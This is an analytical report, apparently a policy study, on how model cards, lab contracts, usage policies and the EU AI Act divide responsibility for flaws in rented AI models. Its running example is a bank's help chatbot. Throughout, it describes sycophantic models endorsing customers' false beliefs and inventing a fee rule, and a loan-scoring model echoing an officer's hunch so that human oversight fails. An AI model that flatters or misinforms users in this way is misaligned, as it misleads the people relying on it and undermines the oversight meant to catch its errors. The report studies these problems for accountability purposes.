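The 2025 scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But the added companies can't account for all of the fall in 2025, since Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed.

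The companies disclosed less about how people use their models, and with what effects, than about most other topics. A lab may know from its logs that many people ask its model about money, but an outsider with only a test score can't estimate how many of them get misleading answers.

The first edition found every company opaque about both the risks of its models and the measures to reduce them. By 2025, companies usually published risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model was trained on the test answers, its published error rate will understate how often it gets new questions wrong.

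IBM scored 95, and the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be better at demanding information, although the index can't show why these companies disclose more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. They also doubt that market pressure will improve disclosure on the topics companies are most secretive about. Laws such as the EU AI Act, whose Annex XII lists what developers must tell integrators, may do more. The index measures only how much a company discloses, so a company with a very sycophantic model could still score 95.

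### Where engineers think their responsibility ends

Better documents won't help if every reader thinks the problem is someone else's. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power, abilities or job. They built systems from ready-made parts and tended to assume that the people before or after them in the chain would deal with possible harms.

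These interviews predate the boom in products built on rented chatbot models, but the same habit would be easy to fall into now. An engineer at the lab might consider sycophancy dealt with once the card mentions it. The bank's team might read "markedly improved" and conclude that the lab has dealt with it. Neither would then test what happens when a customer misstates the fee rule.

The people who design a product's screens, who may not be engineers, also need to understand the model. For *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 user-experience practitioners, who often worked with pre-trained models but lacked support for working out what to build with them. The paper recommends giving designers ways to question a model themselves, as well as information about its limitations. The bank might find an hour of asking the chatbot about fees more useful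 than an hour of reading a system card.

### Sending reports back to the lab

Labs use model cards to share knowledge with integrators, but the bank has no established way to pass its customers' complaints back to the lab. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by Longpre, Appel, Liang and colleagues to borrow methods from computer security, where companies invite outsiders to report faults and sometimes pay them for it.

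The proposal has three parts. The first is a standard form with the details a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency, along with rules on protecting privacy and avoiding harm. The second is a legal and technical "safe harbour" that would protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers have done about them. Appel argues that models with similar data or designs often share flaws, so a report about one could alert the developers and users of others.

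The bank could report the model version, its system prompt, the customer's question and the wrong answer. It should also report how often the error occurs, because sycophancy is a tendency and a single flattering reply shows little. A count of 27 in 100 attempts gives the lab a rate it can try to reproduce and reduce.

The comparison with security is imperfect in other ways. A software company can often patch one hole without changing the rest of the program, while a lab may have to retrain a model and check that it hasn't become colder or less accurate. There is less reason for secrecy, though, because publishing a model's tendency to flatter mostly helps integrators, whereas publishing a security hole helps attackers. The main obstacle may be reluctance. A bank may not want to publicise its chatbot's mistakes, and a lab that receives a report can no longer say it didn't know. In April 2025,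 the researchers were building a prototype website and discussing a pilot of the center.

### Does telling the integrator shift responsibility?

A lab might argue that an integrator accepts the risk if it reads about a flaw and uses the model anyway. Manufacturers have made similar arguments in court after warning a middleman about a dangerous product. The argument has some merit, since the integrator chose the model and knows best how it will be used. If Anthropic reports that its new model guesses more often, and a bank adopts it without repeating its own tests, the bank has been careless.

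But a card usually gives an average over many uses. Suppose a lab reports that its model endorses false beliefs in 5% of tests. Nine-tenths of the tests concern well-known facts, where the rate is 2%, and the rest obscure ones, where it is 32%. Questions about one bank's fees are all obscure, so the bank should expect a rate of about 32%, more than six times the published figure. The separate rates that Mitchell and colleagues wanted would help, although no lab will test every bank's fee rules.

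Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June and the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A bank that needed four weeks to test each version would spend more than a third of its time testing. A card can change even when the model stays the same. OpenAI published HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, then corrected them on 22 September because it had set up the test wrongly.

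Knowing about a flaw does not give an integrator the power to remove it, so how much responsibility a disclosure shifts should depend on what the integrator can do with it. If a lab says that its model writes long answers and explains how to shorten them, it can fairly leave the rest to the integrator. If the lab publishes a rate of sycophancy and a tested prompt that halves it, the integrator should use the prompt, but the lab still has to work on the remaining half. A statement that the model may hallucinate shifts almost no responsibility, because every integrator already knows that.

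If disclosing a flaw shifted all responsibility for it away from the lab, a lab could publish a long list of flaws and fix none. If disclosure shifted no responsibility, labs would have less reason to measure their flaws, since claimants could use the figures against them. Reducing a lab's responsibility only when its disclosures are specific and usable would avoid both problems, and give labs a reason to put the failure rate and the recommended fix on the same page.

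## What usage policies and contracts pass down the chain

The contract determines who must act on a known flaw and who bears the loss if nobody does, whatever the model card discloses. The labs' standard terms put most of the responsibility and most of the loss on the integrator. Some also require the integrator to pass a warning on to its users. If the integrator is a bank, for example, the duty to check an answer can pass from the lab to the bank to the bank's customer without anyone making the model more accurate.

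A business that rents a model usually accepts a main agreement, a *usage policy* (the lab's rules on what customers may do with the model and which safeguards they must add) and extra terms for particular services. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, dates Anthropic's commercial terms to 17 June 2025. The table below uses OpenAI's agreement of 1 May 2025. A new version replaced it on 1 January 2026, but the clauses that ConductAtlas quotes from it, including the exclusion of indirect losses, match the old ones. The last column covers Apache 2.0, a 2004 open-source licence that OpenAI chose for the downloadable gpt-oss models it released in 2025.

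| Question | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google (Gemini API), March 2026 | Apache 2.0, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lab promise accurate answers? | No | No, but the service must match its documentation | No | No |
| Who checks the answers? | The customer, which must also warn its users | The customer | The customer, which chooses "factuality tools" | Whoever uses the model |
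| Which claims will the lab pay for? | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None in these terms | None |
| Which claims must the customer pay for? | Those about its inputs or breaches of the usage policy | Those about its application, its content or breaches of the agreement | None in these terms | Those caused by any warranty it adds |
| What is the most the lab will pay for other losses? | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | No figure in these terms | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

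The Gemini terms supplement Google's general API terms, which is where an integrator would look for a cap.

### Accuracy and the duty to check

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the bank must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and where a person should review them. It must also tell its customers not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Some integrators pass this warning on almost word for word. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that contain the same sentence.

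The warning doesn't suit the bank's chatbot very well. The bank installed the chatbot so that customers wouldn't have to read the fee schedule, but now has to tell them to check its answers against the schedule or a similar source. As calculated earlier, checking would take most customers more time than it was worth. In the trial of warning labels, even strong labels did not reliably reduce the influence of flattery.

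None of the three labs mentions sycophancy or excess length in its terms of service. Google comes closest to naming a remedy for a known flaw. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) makes customers responsible for choosing the safety settings and "factuality tools" they need. OpenAI bills customers for usage as OpenAI calculates it and doesn't normally refund fees, so the bank pays for the three unwanted paragraphs of padding.

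In its contract, OpenAI refuses to guarantee that it will correct defects, but it promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation said that a model endorsed false beliefs in fewer than 5% of cases on a named test, a bank using the model might be able to hold OpenAI to that figure. A lab therefore has a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to call a model "improved" without giving a number.

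Some terms even make the integrator's own fixes harder. Google sells a service that bases Gemini's answers on web searches, and it forbids customers to modify those answers or add other content to them without its written permission. The bank could still ask the model to be brief, but it couldn't trim a long answer afterwards or insert the correct fee rule. Google lets customers store the answers to evaluate and improve how they are displayed, but forbids customers to "analyze" them, so it is unclear whether the bank could study them for errors. Anthropic bans customers from training an AI model on Claude's answers without permission. Read literally, this would cover a small model that the bank trained on its own chat logs to flag flattering replies.

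All three labs promise not to use paying businesses' data to improve their models, though OpenAI makes an exception if the customer agrees. This protects the bank's customers, but it also makes the lab unlikely to discover the midnight balance check from the bank's logs. Anthropic invites people to report inaccurate answers by email but does not require them to.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. The labs' indemnities cover intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend its indemnity to the model's answers, but only against claims that they infringe someone's intellectual property. If the chatbot had copied its four paragraphs on budgeting from a published guide and the publisher sued the bank, the lab might have to defend the bank. The lab would not have to do so if a customer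 sued because the chatbot had invented a rule or endorsed a misunderstanding.

OpenAI withdraws even the copyright protection if the bank modified the answer, ignored a relevant citation or safety feature, or combined the answer with a product that OpenAI did not supply. Read literally, the last exception could include the bank's own website.

Other indemnities protect the lab. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to their applications. If the misled customer sued OpenAI instead of the bank, the bank might have to pay OpenAI's lawyers, even if OpenAI's training had caused the flattery. Anthropic asks for less, but it requires customers to cover claims related to their own or their users' inputs. A sycophantic answer is by definition a reaction to something the user typed, so Anthropic could argue that a claim about such an answer relates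 to an input.

For other losses, both labs cap what they owe at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and they exclude indirect losses such as lost business. In the earlier example, wrong answers cost the bank's customers £4,000 a year. If the bank paid its lab £1,000 a year, reimbursed those customers in full and then won a claim against the lab, it would recover at most a quarter of the money. Neither agreement caps the bank's own duty to indemnify the lab.

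Both labs exclude liability for indirect losses, even foreseeable ones, so a lab's knowledge of a flaw doesn't by itself help the bank. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which a bank could try to invoke if the lab had measured a serious flaw, done nothing and told nobody. Anthropic's standard terms contain no such exception. Courts do not always enforce limits like these, and new EU rules stop companies from contracting out of liability to people their products injure. But both labs require arbitration, so the bank would probably not begin in court. A British bank that used Claude would take its case to a single arbitrator in Dublin, who would apply Irish law.

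People who use a lab's own chatbot accept similar limits. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October, users agree not to rely on answers without confirming them. Anthropic limits its total liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. Anthropic also warns users that answers may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail", but experimental evidence suggests that users are the least able to act on this warning.

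### Human review in high-risk uses

Usage policies mostly forbid misuse, such as fraud, but also require some safeguards against bad answers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, sets two conditions for recommendations in fields such as law, medicine, credit, insurance and hiring. First, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change it and remains responsible for its accuracy. Second, the person the recommendation concerns must be told that AI helped produce it.

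The question about the monthly fee falls outside these rules, because Anthropic exempts general information and the application of a fixed rule that needs no judgment about the individual. The bank only has to disclose that customers are talking to an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the interface. If the customer then asks whether to sell shares in a particular fund to keep £1,000 in the account, an answer would be a personalised recommendation about a specific investment, so a qualified employee would have to review it first. Because a single message can trigger the review requirement, the bank has to build a way to detect such questions.

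An earlier update from Anthropic limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs. The current policy applies them when the advice or decision concerns an individual, so it clearly covers a bank that uses Claude internally to decide loan applications. Anthropic waives human review for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim. This spares claimants a delay, but it leaves the insurer exposed to false claims if the model tends to accept whatever claimants say.

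OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Google bans customers from using the Gemini API for medical advice and tells them not to rely on it for financial or legal advice. Google's terms don't define financial advice, so a cautious bank might wonder whether explaining how to avoid a fee counts.

### Rules built into the model

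The labs also divide control through training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions should prevail in a conflict. Both rank the lab's rules above the integrator's instructions, and generally rank the integrator's instructions above the user's.

In the February 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, which OpenAI has since revised several times, the rules on length and style are guidelines that the model may drop whenever the context suggests something else. The bank can therefore ask for formal, two-sentence answers. OpenAI gives more weight to its rules against lying and sycophancy. The facts in an answer should not change because of how the user phrased the question, and a hint in the conversation cannot override this. However, an explicit instruction from the integrator can override some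 honesty defaults.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets firmer limits. An integrator may give Claude a different name and personality, restrict it to certain topics and change many of its defaults, but may not direct it to deceive users in ways that harm their interests or to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. The bank could stop its chatbot from discussing other banks' fees, but the chatbot should still tell customers that it can't discuss them. The bank could also ask for a warm tone, but couldn't have the chatbot reassure customers with a false account of the fee rule.

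These documents describe what the labs are aiming for, and the models often fall short, as the earlier test results for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 show. The documents are still useful evidence of who is responsible for a flaw. A model that flatters a customer without being asked fails the lab's own specification, so the lab can hardly blame the flattery on the bank's settings. Excess length is different because the lab has given the bank a setting to control it.

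The published rules and the contracts also assign control and losses to different parties. The lab keeps control over training the model to be honest, but under the contract the bank bears most of the loss when that training fails.

### When the lab changes or withdraws a model

Many APIs let an integrator request a dated version of a model, so updates don't reach its product until the integrator switches versions. The lab still decides when to withdraw the old version. Anthropic's developer documentation has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, although its commercial terms allow it to end the agreement on 30 days' notice. Google promises reasonable notice "where reasonably possible" when it discontinues a service, in a clause quoted by ConductAtlas (2026). Anthropic promises consumers less than developers, reserving the right to change its consumer services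 at any time without notice.

OpenAI lets business customers end their agreement if an update materially reduces what a service can do. It will notify them of the reduction, and they then have five business days to decide. Ending the agreement takes a further 30 days. If the bank needs four weeks to test a model, this right will expire about three weeks before it has the results. OpenAI also judges first whether functionality has fallen, and it is unclear whether a model that had become more flattering would count as a reduction.

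After a forced model change, the bank keeps its system prompt but can't assume it still works, because models can respond very differently to the same instruction, as the retrieval experiment showed. The bank can reuse its test questions, because the right answers haven't changed, but it has to run them all again. With 60 days' notice and four weeks of testing, it would have about a month to rewrite the prompt and repeat the tests if the new model failed.

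Fine-tuning is harder to carry over because the changes are in the withdrawn model's weights. Google may keep a customer's tuning data for tuning a replacement when the supported models change. The bank would then have to test the result as a new model.

An integrator that downloads an Apache-licensed model can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. Its prompts and test results stay valid, but the model's flaws also remain, since the integrator gets no improvements until it downloads another version.

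### Whether the bargain is reasonable

Labs have good reasons to limit their liability. They rent the same model to quiz apps and clinics, often without knowing how each customer uses it, and the integrator is better placed to judge how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example of 5,000 integrators, sycophancy caused £9.9 million of harm a year, or £1,980 per integrator on average. If a lab had to pay for all of it and couldn't tell its customers apart, it might add £1,980 to every bill. An ordinary integrator caused only £1,000 of harm, so it would be subsidising the clinics. With a cap on the lab's liability, each integrator can insure against its own risk. Anthropic describes the liability limits in its commercial terms as an "essential basis of the bargain".

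But if the lab in that example were fully liable for the harm, it would retrain the model. Its total cost, including the harm that remained, would then fall to £5.96 million, or £1,192 per integrator, which would remove about 40% of the feared price rise. Under the present terms the lab pays for almost none of the harm, so it gains from retraining only if the model's better behaviour wins or keeps enough customers.

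The argument for caps also depends on integrators knowing what risk they are accepting, but they can't inspect the weights, and model cards rarely give the figures they need. The bank can run its own tests on the chatbot, which is a reason to hold it responsible for errors those tests would reveal, but a much weaker reason to hold it responsible for flattery that it has found and can't remove.

Large customers can sometimes get better terms. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, adds a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service, and lifts the liability cap for deaths and injuries caused by negligence. These changes may be due more to procurement law than to hard bargaining. Government customers are still solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of answers, and OpenAI still doesn't promise to correct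 defects. Some private firms can bargain too, as the banks in Singapore had begun to do, but a small tutoring company probably can't.

Labs could make a narrower promise at a modest cost. A lab might guarantee the sycophancy rate it measured for a particular version on a published test, and refund part of the fees if independent testers found a much higher rate. It wouldn't need to know anything about its customers' businesses, and it could never owe more than they paid. The bank would remain responsible for its fee schedule, its prompt and its choice to use a chatbot at all.

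There is little public evidence on how strictly labs enforce the duties they pass down. Anthropic has a team that monitors compliance with its usage policy and can warn customers, slow their access, suspend them or cut them off. Customers must also answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information. Google logs paying customers' prompts and the model's answers for a limited period to detect prohibited uses. This monitoring works well for misuse that appears in the text, such as attempted fraud. It can't easily show whether a qualified employee at a bank read an answer before the bank's customer did, because that review happens inside the bank.

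The bank's customers are not parties to its contract with the lab, so they probably can't enforce the review requirement. The requirement may matter mainly after something goes wrong. If the bank skipped a review and a customer lost money, the lab could cite the breach in its own defence, even if it had never checked that the bank was doing the reviews.

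## How the EU AI Act divides duties along the value chain

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the stronger one usually writes it, but a statute can set duties that neither can easily bargain away. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets such duties for the whole chain of businesses between a lab and the public, which EU lawyers call the value chain. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the strictest duties, relaxed one on staff training and spelled out what a developer must tell a company that puts the developer's AI system to a riskier use.

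The Act's strictest duties depend on what the AI is used for. Scoring loan applicants and ranking job candidates are *high-risk* uses, but answering questions about a monthly fee is not. The bank's help chatbot is therefore subject to almost no rules about flattery and guessing, while the same model would be subject to many if the bank used it to score loan applicants.

### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

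*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the Act's definitions. A *provider* develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A *downstream provider* is a provider whose system contains an AI model, whether it made the model itself or obtained it under contract.

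A "system" is the finished product, including the model, its instructions and the screen the customer sees. The lab is the provider of the model. The bank is the downstream provider of the chatbot because it built the chatbot and put its own name on it, and it is also the deployer because it uses the chatbot to serve customers. If the bank had bought a ready-made chatbot under a vendor's name, the vendor would be the provider and the bank only the deployer.

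The Act places no duties on the bank's customer because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. But a self-employed lawyer who uses a chatbot for client work counts as a deployer.

The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. A British bank whose chatbot answers customers in Ireland would have to comply.

### The duties and when they start

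The dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, part of a non-profit organisation's online edition of the Act.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the model to integrators (Article 53) | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Provider of a very capable model | 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Provider of the chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
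| Meet the high-risk requirements (Article 16) | Provider of the high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Follow the instructions and supervise the system (Article 26) | Deployer of the high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Help a company that becomes the new provider (Article 25) | First provider of the system | 2 December 2027 |

The last three start on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. For the first year of the model duties, the Commission could not fine labs that ignored them. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026.

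For the bank, the most useful duty already in force is in *Article 53*, from the European Commission's edition of the Act. The lab must give integrators enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of its model and to meet their own legal duties. It must also cover a minimum list of topics, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII*, including the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, number of parameters, licence, input limits and training data. The list doesn't include error rates, test results or behavioural flaws, so a lab could complete it without mentioning that its model endorses false beliefs.

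Completing the list is probably not enough, because the general standard applies too. A bank can hardly have a good understanding of a model's limitations if nobody has told it that the model flatters. A lab could still argue that one sentence about flattery meets the standard, and the Act doesn't require it to disclose a failure rate. The lab must record its evaluation results and give them to regulators on request, but integrators such as the bank have no clear right to see them.

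Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to give integrators this documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. A small company that downloads an exempt model may therefore have to find its flaws on its own.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

*Systemic risk* is the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the lab must test such a model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

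Labs can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. The Code covers guessing only as a possible source of systemic risk. An appendix lists tendencies that labs should consider when they look for such sources, including hallucination and a lack of reliable performance. The closest entry to flattery is a tendency to manipulate or deceive.

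A lab that follows the Code has to consider whether such a tendency could contribute to large-scale harm, but it doesn't have to reduce the tendency for its own sake. One customer's £10 fee is far too small to be a systemic risk, although a regulator could argue that the same flaw is one when it is repeated in hundreds of millions of conversations. The Commission seems to be focused on safety incidents instead. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

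The Code's chapter on transparency may help the bank more. Labs that sign it promise to answer integrators' requests for further information about a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The bank could ask how often the model agrees with a customer's false belief. If the lab had measured this, it would struggle to justify withholding the figure, although the Act protects trade secrets.

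The Code also addresses the problem of many hands within a lab. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that labs must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and checking that the work is sound. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A lab could organize its work on sycophancy the same way, with one named person answerable for the failure rate and another checking the figure. The Code requires this only if the lab treats sycophancy as part of a systemic risk.

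The Code carries limited weight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the full text of the Omnibus, states that following a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

### High-risk systems, ordinary chatbots and staff training

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can supervise it. The system must also be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists further steps. Before release, the system must go through a *conformity assessment*, a formal check against the Act's requirements. The provider must also sign a declaration that the system complies, attach the CE mark found on many European products, register the system and correct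 any faults.

Deployers have lighter duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay and stop using it. The bank lacked this kind of reporting channel when its customers complained about the fee chatbot, but the Act provides it only for high-risk systems.

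For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty is disclosure. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires the provider to ensure that people know by their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider whose system generates text must also mark it so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, with some exceptions. Article 50 does not cover whether the text is true, flattering or too long.

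The Omnibus weakened a duty that could have helped companies notice these flaws. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The new wording, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the company's behalf, so it has never required the bank to teach its customers about AI.

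EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, counts this among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakened. The EU justified the change by saying that a strict duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones. The change may matter little for flattery, since the experiments on users suggest that general knowledge of AI does little to protect them from it. It could matter more for the few employees who choose the model, write its system prompt and read the complaints.

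### When another company becomes the provider

A system can change hands and purposes after its first provider releases it. The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways in which another company takes over as the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The two companies can agree in their contract to divide the duties differently.
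- It makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original conformity assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a general office assistant to score loan applicants.

The first provider then stops being the provider of that system, but under the 2024 Act it must give the new provider necessary information, technical access and other assistance. The Omnibus later specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, access for testing, and "informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes".

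This is the closest the Act comes to a duty about known flaws. If a lab has found that its assistant endorses false beliefs in 5% of tests, and this affects whether a loan-scoring system is accurate enough, the lab should tell the new provider. But Article 25 doesn't define "known", and the Omnibus's 47 recitals, where EU laws usually explain their aims, don't discuss the change. Article 25 also doesn't require the first provider to run any tests, so developers still have the incentive, described earlier, not to measure a flaw.

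However, the first provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

A separate paragraph of the Act requires anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool or component for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added the words "AI model", so the paragraph now clearly covers a lab that rents out a model with no product around it. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the paragraph would require a lab that gives away such a model's weights to sign an agreement with every bank that used them for lending. It is hard to see how this would work when anyone can download the weights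 without contacting the lab.

### Retraining the model

A company that fine-tunes a model may also become the provider of a new *model*, with duties under Article 53. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company whose fine-tuning uses more than that must document its changes, but not the whole model.

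Hardly any integrator will reach this threshold. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text it processes. If the lab trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the bank would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A set of 2,000 rewritten conversations might contain 2 million tokens, which is 2.5 million times fewer.

Yet fine-tuning on that scale can make a known flaw much worse, as the warmth experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed. Computing power is a poor guide to whether a model has become more sycophantic, though it may be a reasonable guide to whether someone has built a much more capable one. A bank that retrained its help chatbot in this way would take on no new duties as a model provider.

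### The bank's help chatbot

Suppose the bank opens its help chatbot to customers in Ireland, and one of them asks how to avoid the monthly fee. The lab must already have given the bank its model documentation. The bank must tell the customer that the chatbot is AI and take some steps to train its staff. The bank may also have to add the machine-readable mark to the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot was on the market before 2 August 2026, the bank had an extra four months, until 2 December, to add the mark.

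The companies could do all of this perfectly and the chatbot could still agree with the customer's mistake, invent the midnight balance check and add four paragraphs of advice. No article limits any of these three flaws in such a chatbot. Article 5 of the Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where these cause significant harm or are likely to. The ban would not cover a £10 fee, though it might cover a companion app that manipulated a vulnerable person into serious debt.

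The Act therefore gives the lab a duty to tell the bank about the model's limitations, but gives neither company a duty to fix the flattery. Any fines would go to public budgets, so the customer would have to seek compensation under other laws. The Act leaves EU consumer protection law in force, and the bank might have broken that law by misinforming the customer about a fee.

There is a good argument for this light treatment. The invented fee errors cost the bank's customers £4,000 a year in total, and a conformity assessment could easily cost more. If every shop and tutoring app had to complete one, many would go without a chatbot or use one illegally. But the argument doesn't apply to the lab, since one improvement to the model would help thousands of integrators. The Act doesn't require labs to measure flattery in general use and publish the rate, though this would be cheap by comparison.

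### The same model in the loan department

If the bank uses the same model to score loan applicants, it will have the full duties of a high-risk provider from 2 December 2027, because the Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The bank will also be the deployer, so it will have to follow the instructions it wrote as provider.

The lab's duties to the bank depend on how the bank became the provider. If the bank adapted a finished assistant that the lab sells, it changed the purpose of the lab's system. The lab must then tell the bank about known limitations, unless the lab has ruled out high-risk use. If the bank rented only a model and built its own scoring system around it, the bank is the provider of a new system, because there was no earlier one to change. The lab's duties then come from Article 53 and the written agreement. Some products that labs sell through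 an API could fit either case.

Flattery would work differently here because the user is now a loan officer. Suppose an officer adds the note "I have doubts about this one" to some applications, and the bank tests the model on 400 old applications. The model recommends refusing 80 of them without the note, and the same 80 plus 36 more with it. The note changes 9% of the recommendations without adding any facts about the applicants. If officers wrote such notes on 2,000 applications a year, about 180 people would get a worse recommendation because the model followed an officer's hunch.

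The Act would give the bank several reasons to find this problem. The bank would have to assess risks, test accuracy and state the results. As a deployer using AI for credit scoring, it would also have to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which examines how the system could harm people's rights. It would have to tell applicants about the AI, and those it refused could ask for an explanation of the AI's role in the decision.

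The Act relies heavily on human oversight, which could fail in this case. The officer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but a sycophantic model repeats the officer's own opinion, which makes the opinion look independently confirmed. The easiest remedy is for the bank to keep officers' notes from the model until it has scored the application. The lab can help by telling the bank that the model is easily swayed, so that the bank knows to run the test.

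Unlike most deployers, a bank can meet the Act's duty to monitor the system by following the EU's financial rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but rules written for general governance may not prompt anyone to check the system for flattery.

### Uses on the borderline

It isn't always clear when a purpose has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Employees in the hiring department still rank candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Schnurr doubts whether this is close enough to hiring decisions to make the company a high-risk provider. If it is, many ordinary deployers would become providers under the Act.

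The same could happen at the bank. A loan officer who asks a general assistant to "summarise why this applicant is risky" will probably get a summary that leans towards refusal, whatever is in the file. The assistant has then influenced the decision, even though the bank may never have decided to use AI for lending. Requiring staff to ask neutral questions would help, and so would removing the assistant from the loan department.

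Updates raise a similar problem. In another of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a hiring tool replaces the model inside it with a newer one, which greatly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the vendor planned for in its original conformity assessment. Vendors can therefore influence who has to repeat the assessment later by how broadly they define the first one.

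### Does the exception empty the new duty?

A lab could avoid telling new providers about its system's known failures by writing "not for high-risk use" in its terms. The phrase is easy to add, and the integrators who most need the information would lose it. If every large lab did this, the list that the Omnibus added to Article 25 would be almost useless.

One reply is that a provider can't rely on excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote them. Its system's intended purpose would then include those uses, and the provider could itself owe the full high-risk duties. This is how datalawgy's analysis, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, explains the draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to *AI Act Update*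 (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy, for example, sets conditions for using Claude to make recommendations about credit and hiring. A lab with such a policy would find it hard to argue that it had clearly ruled these uses out.

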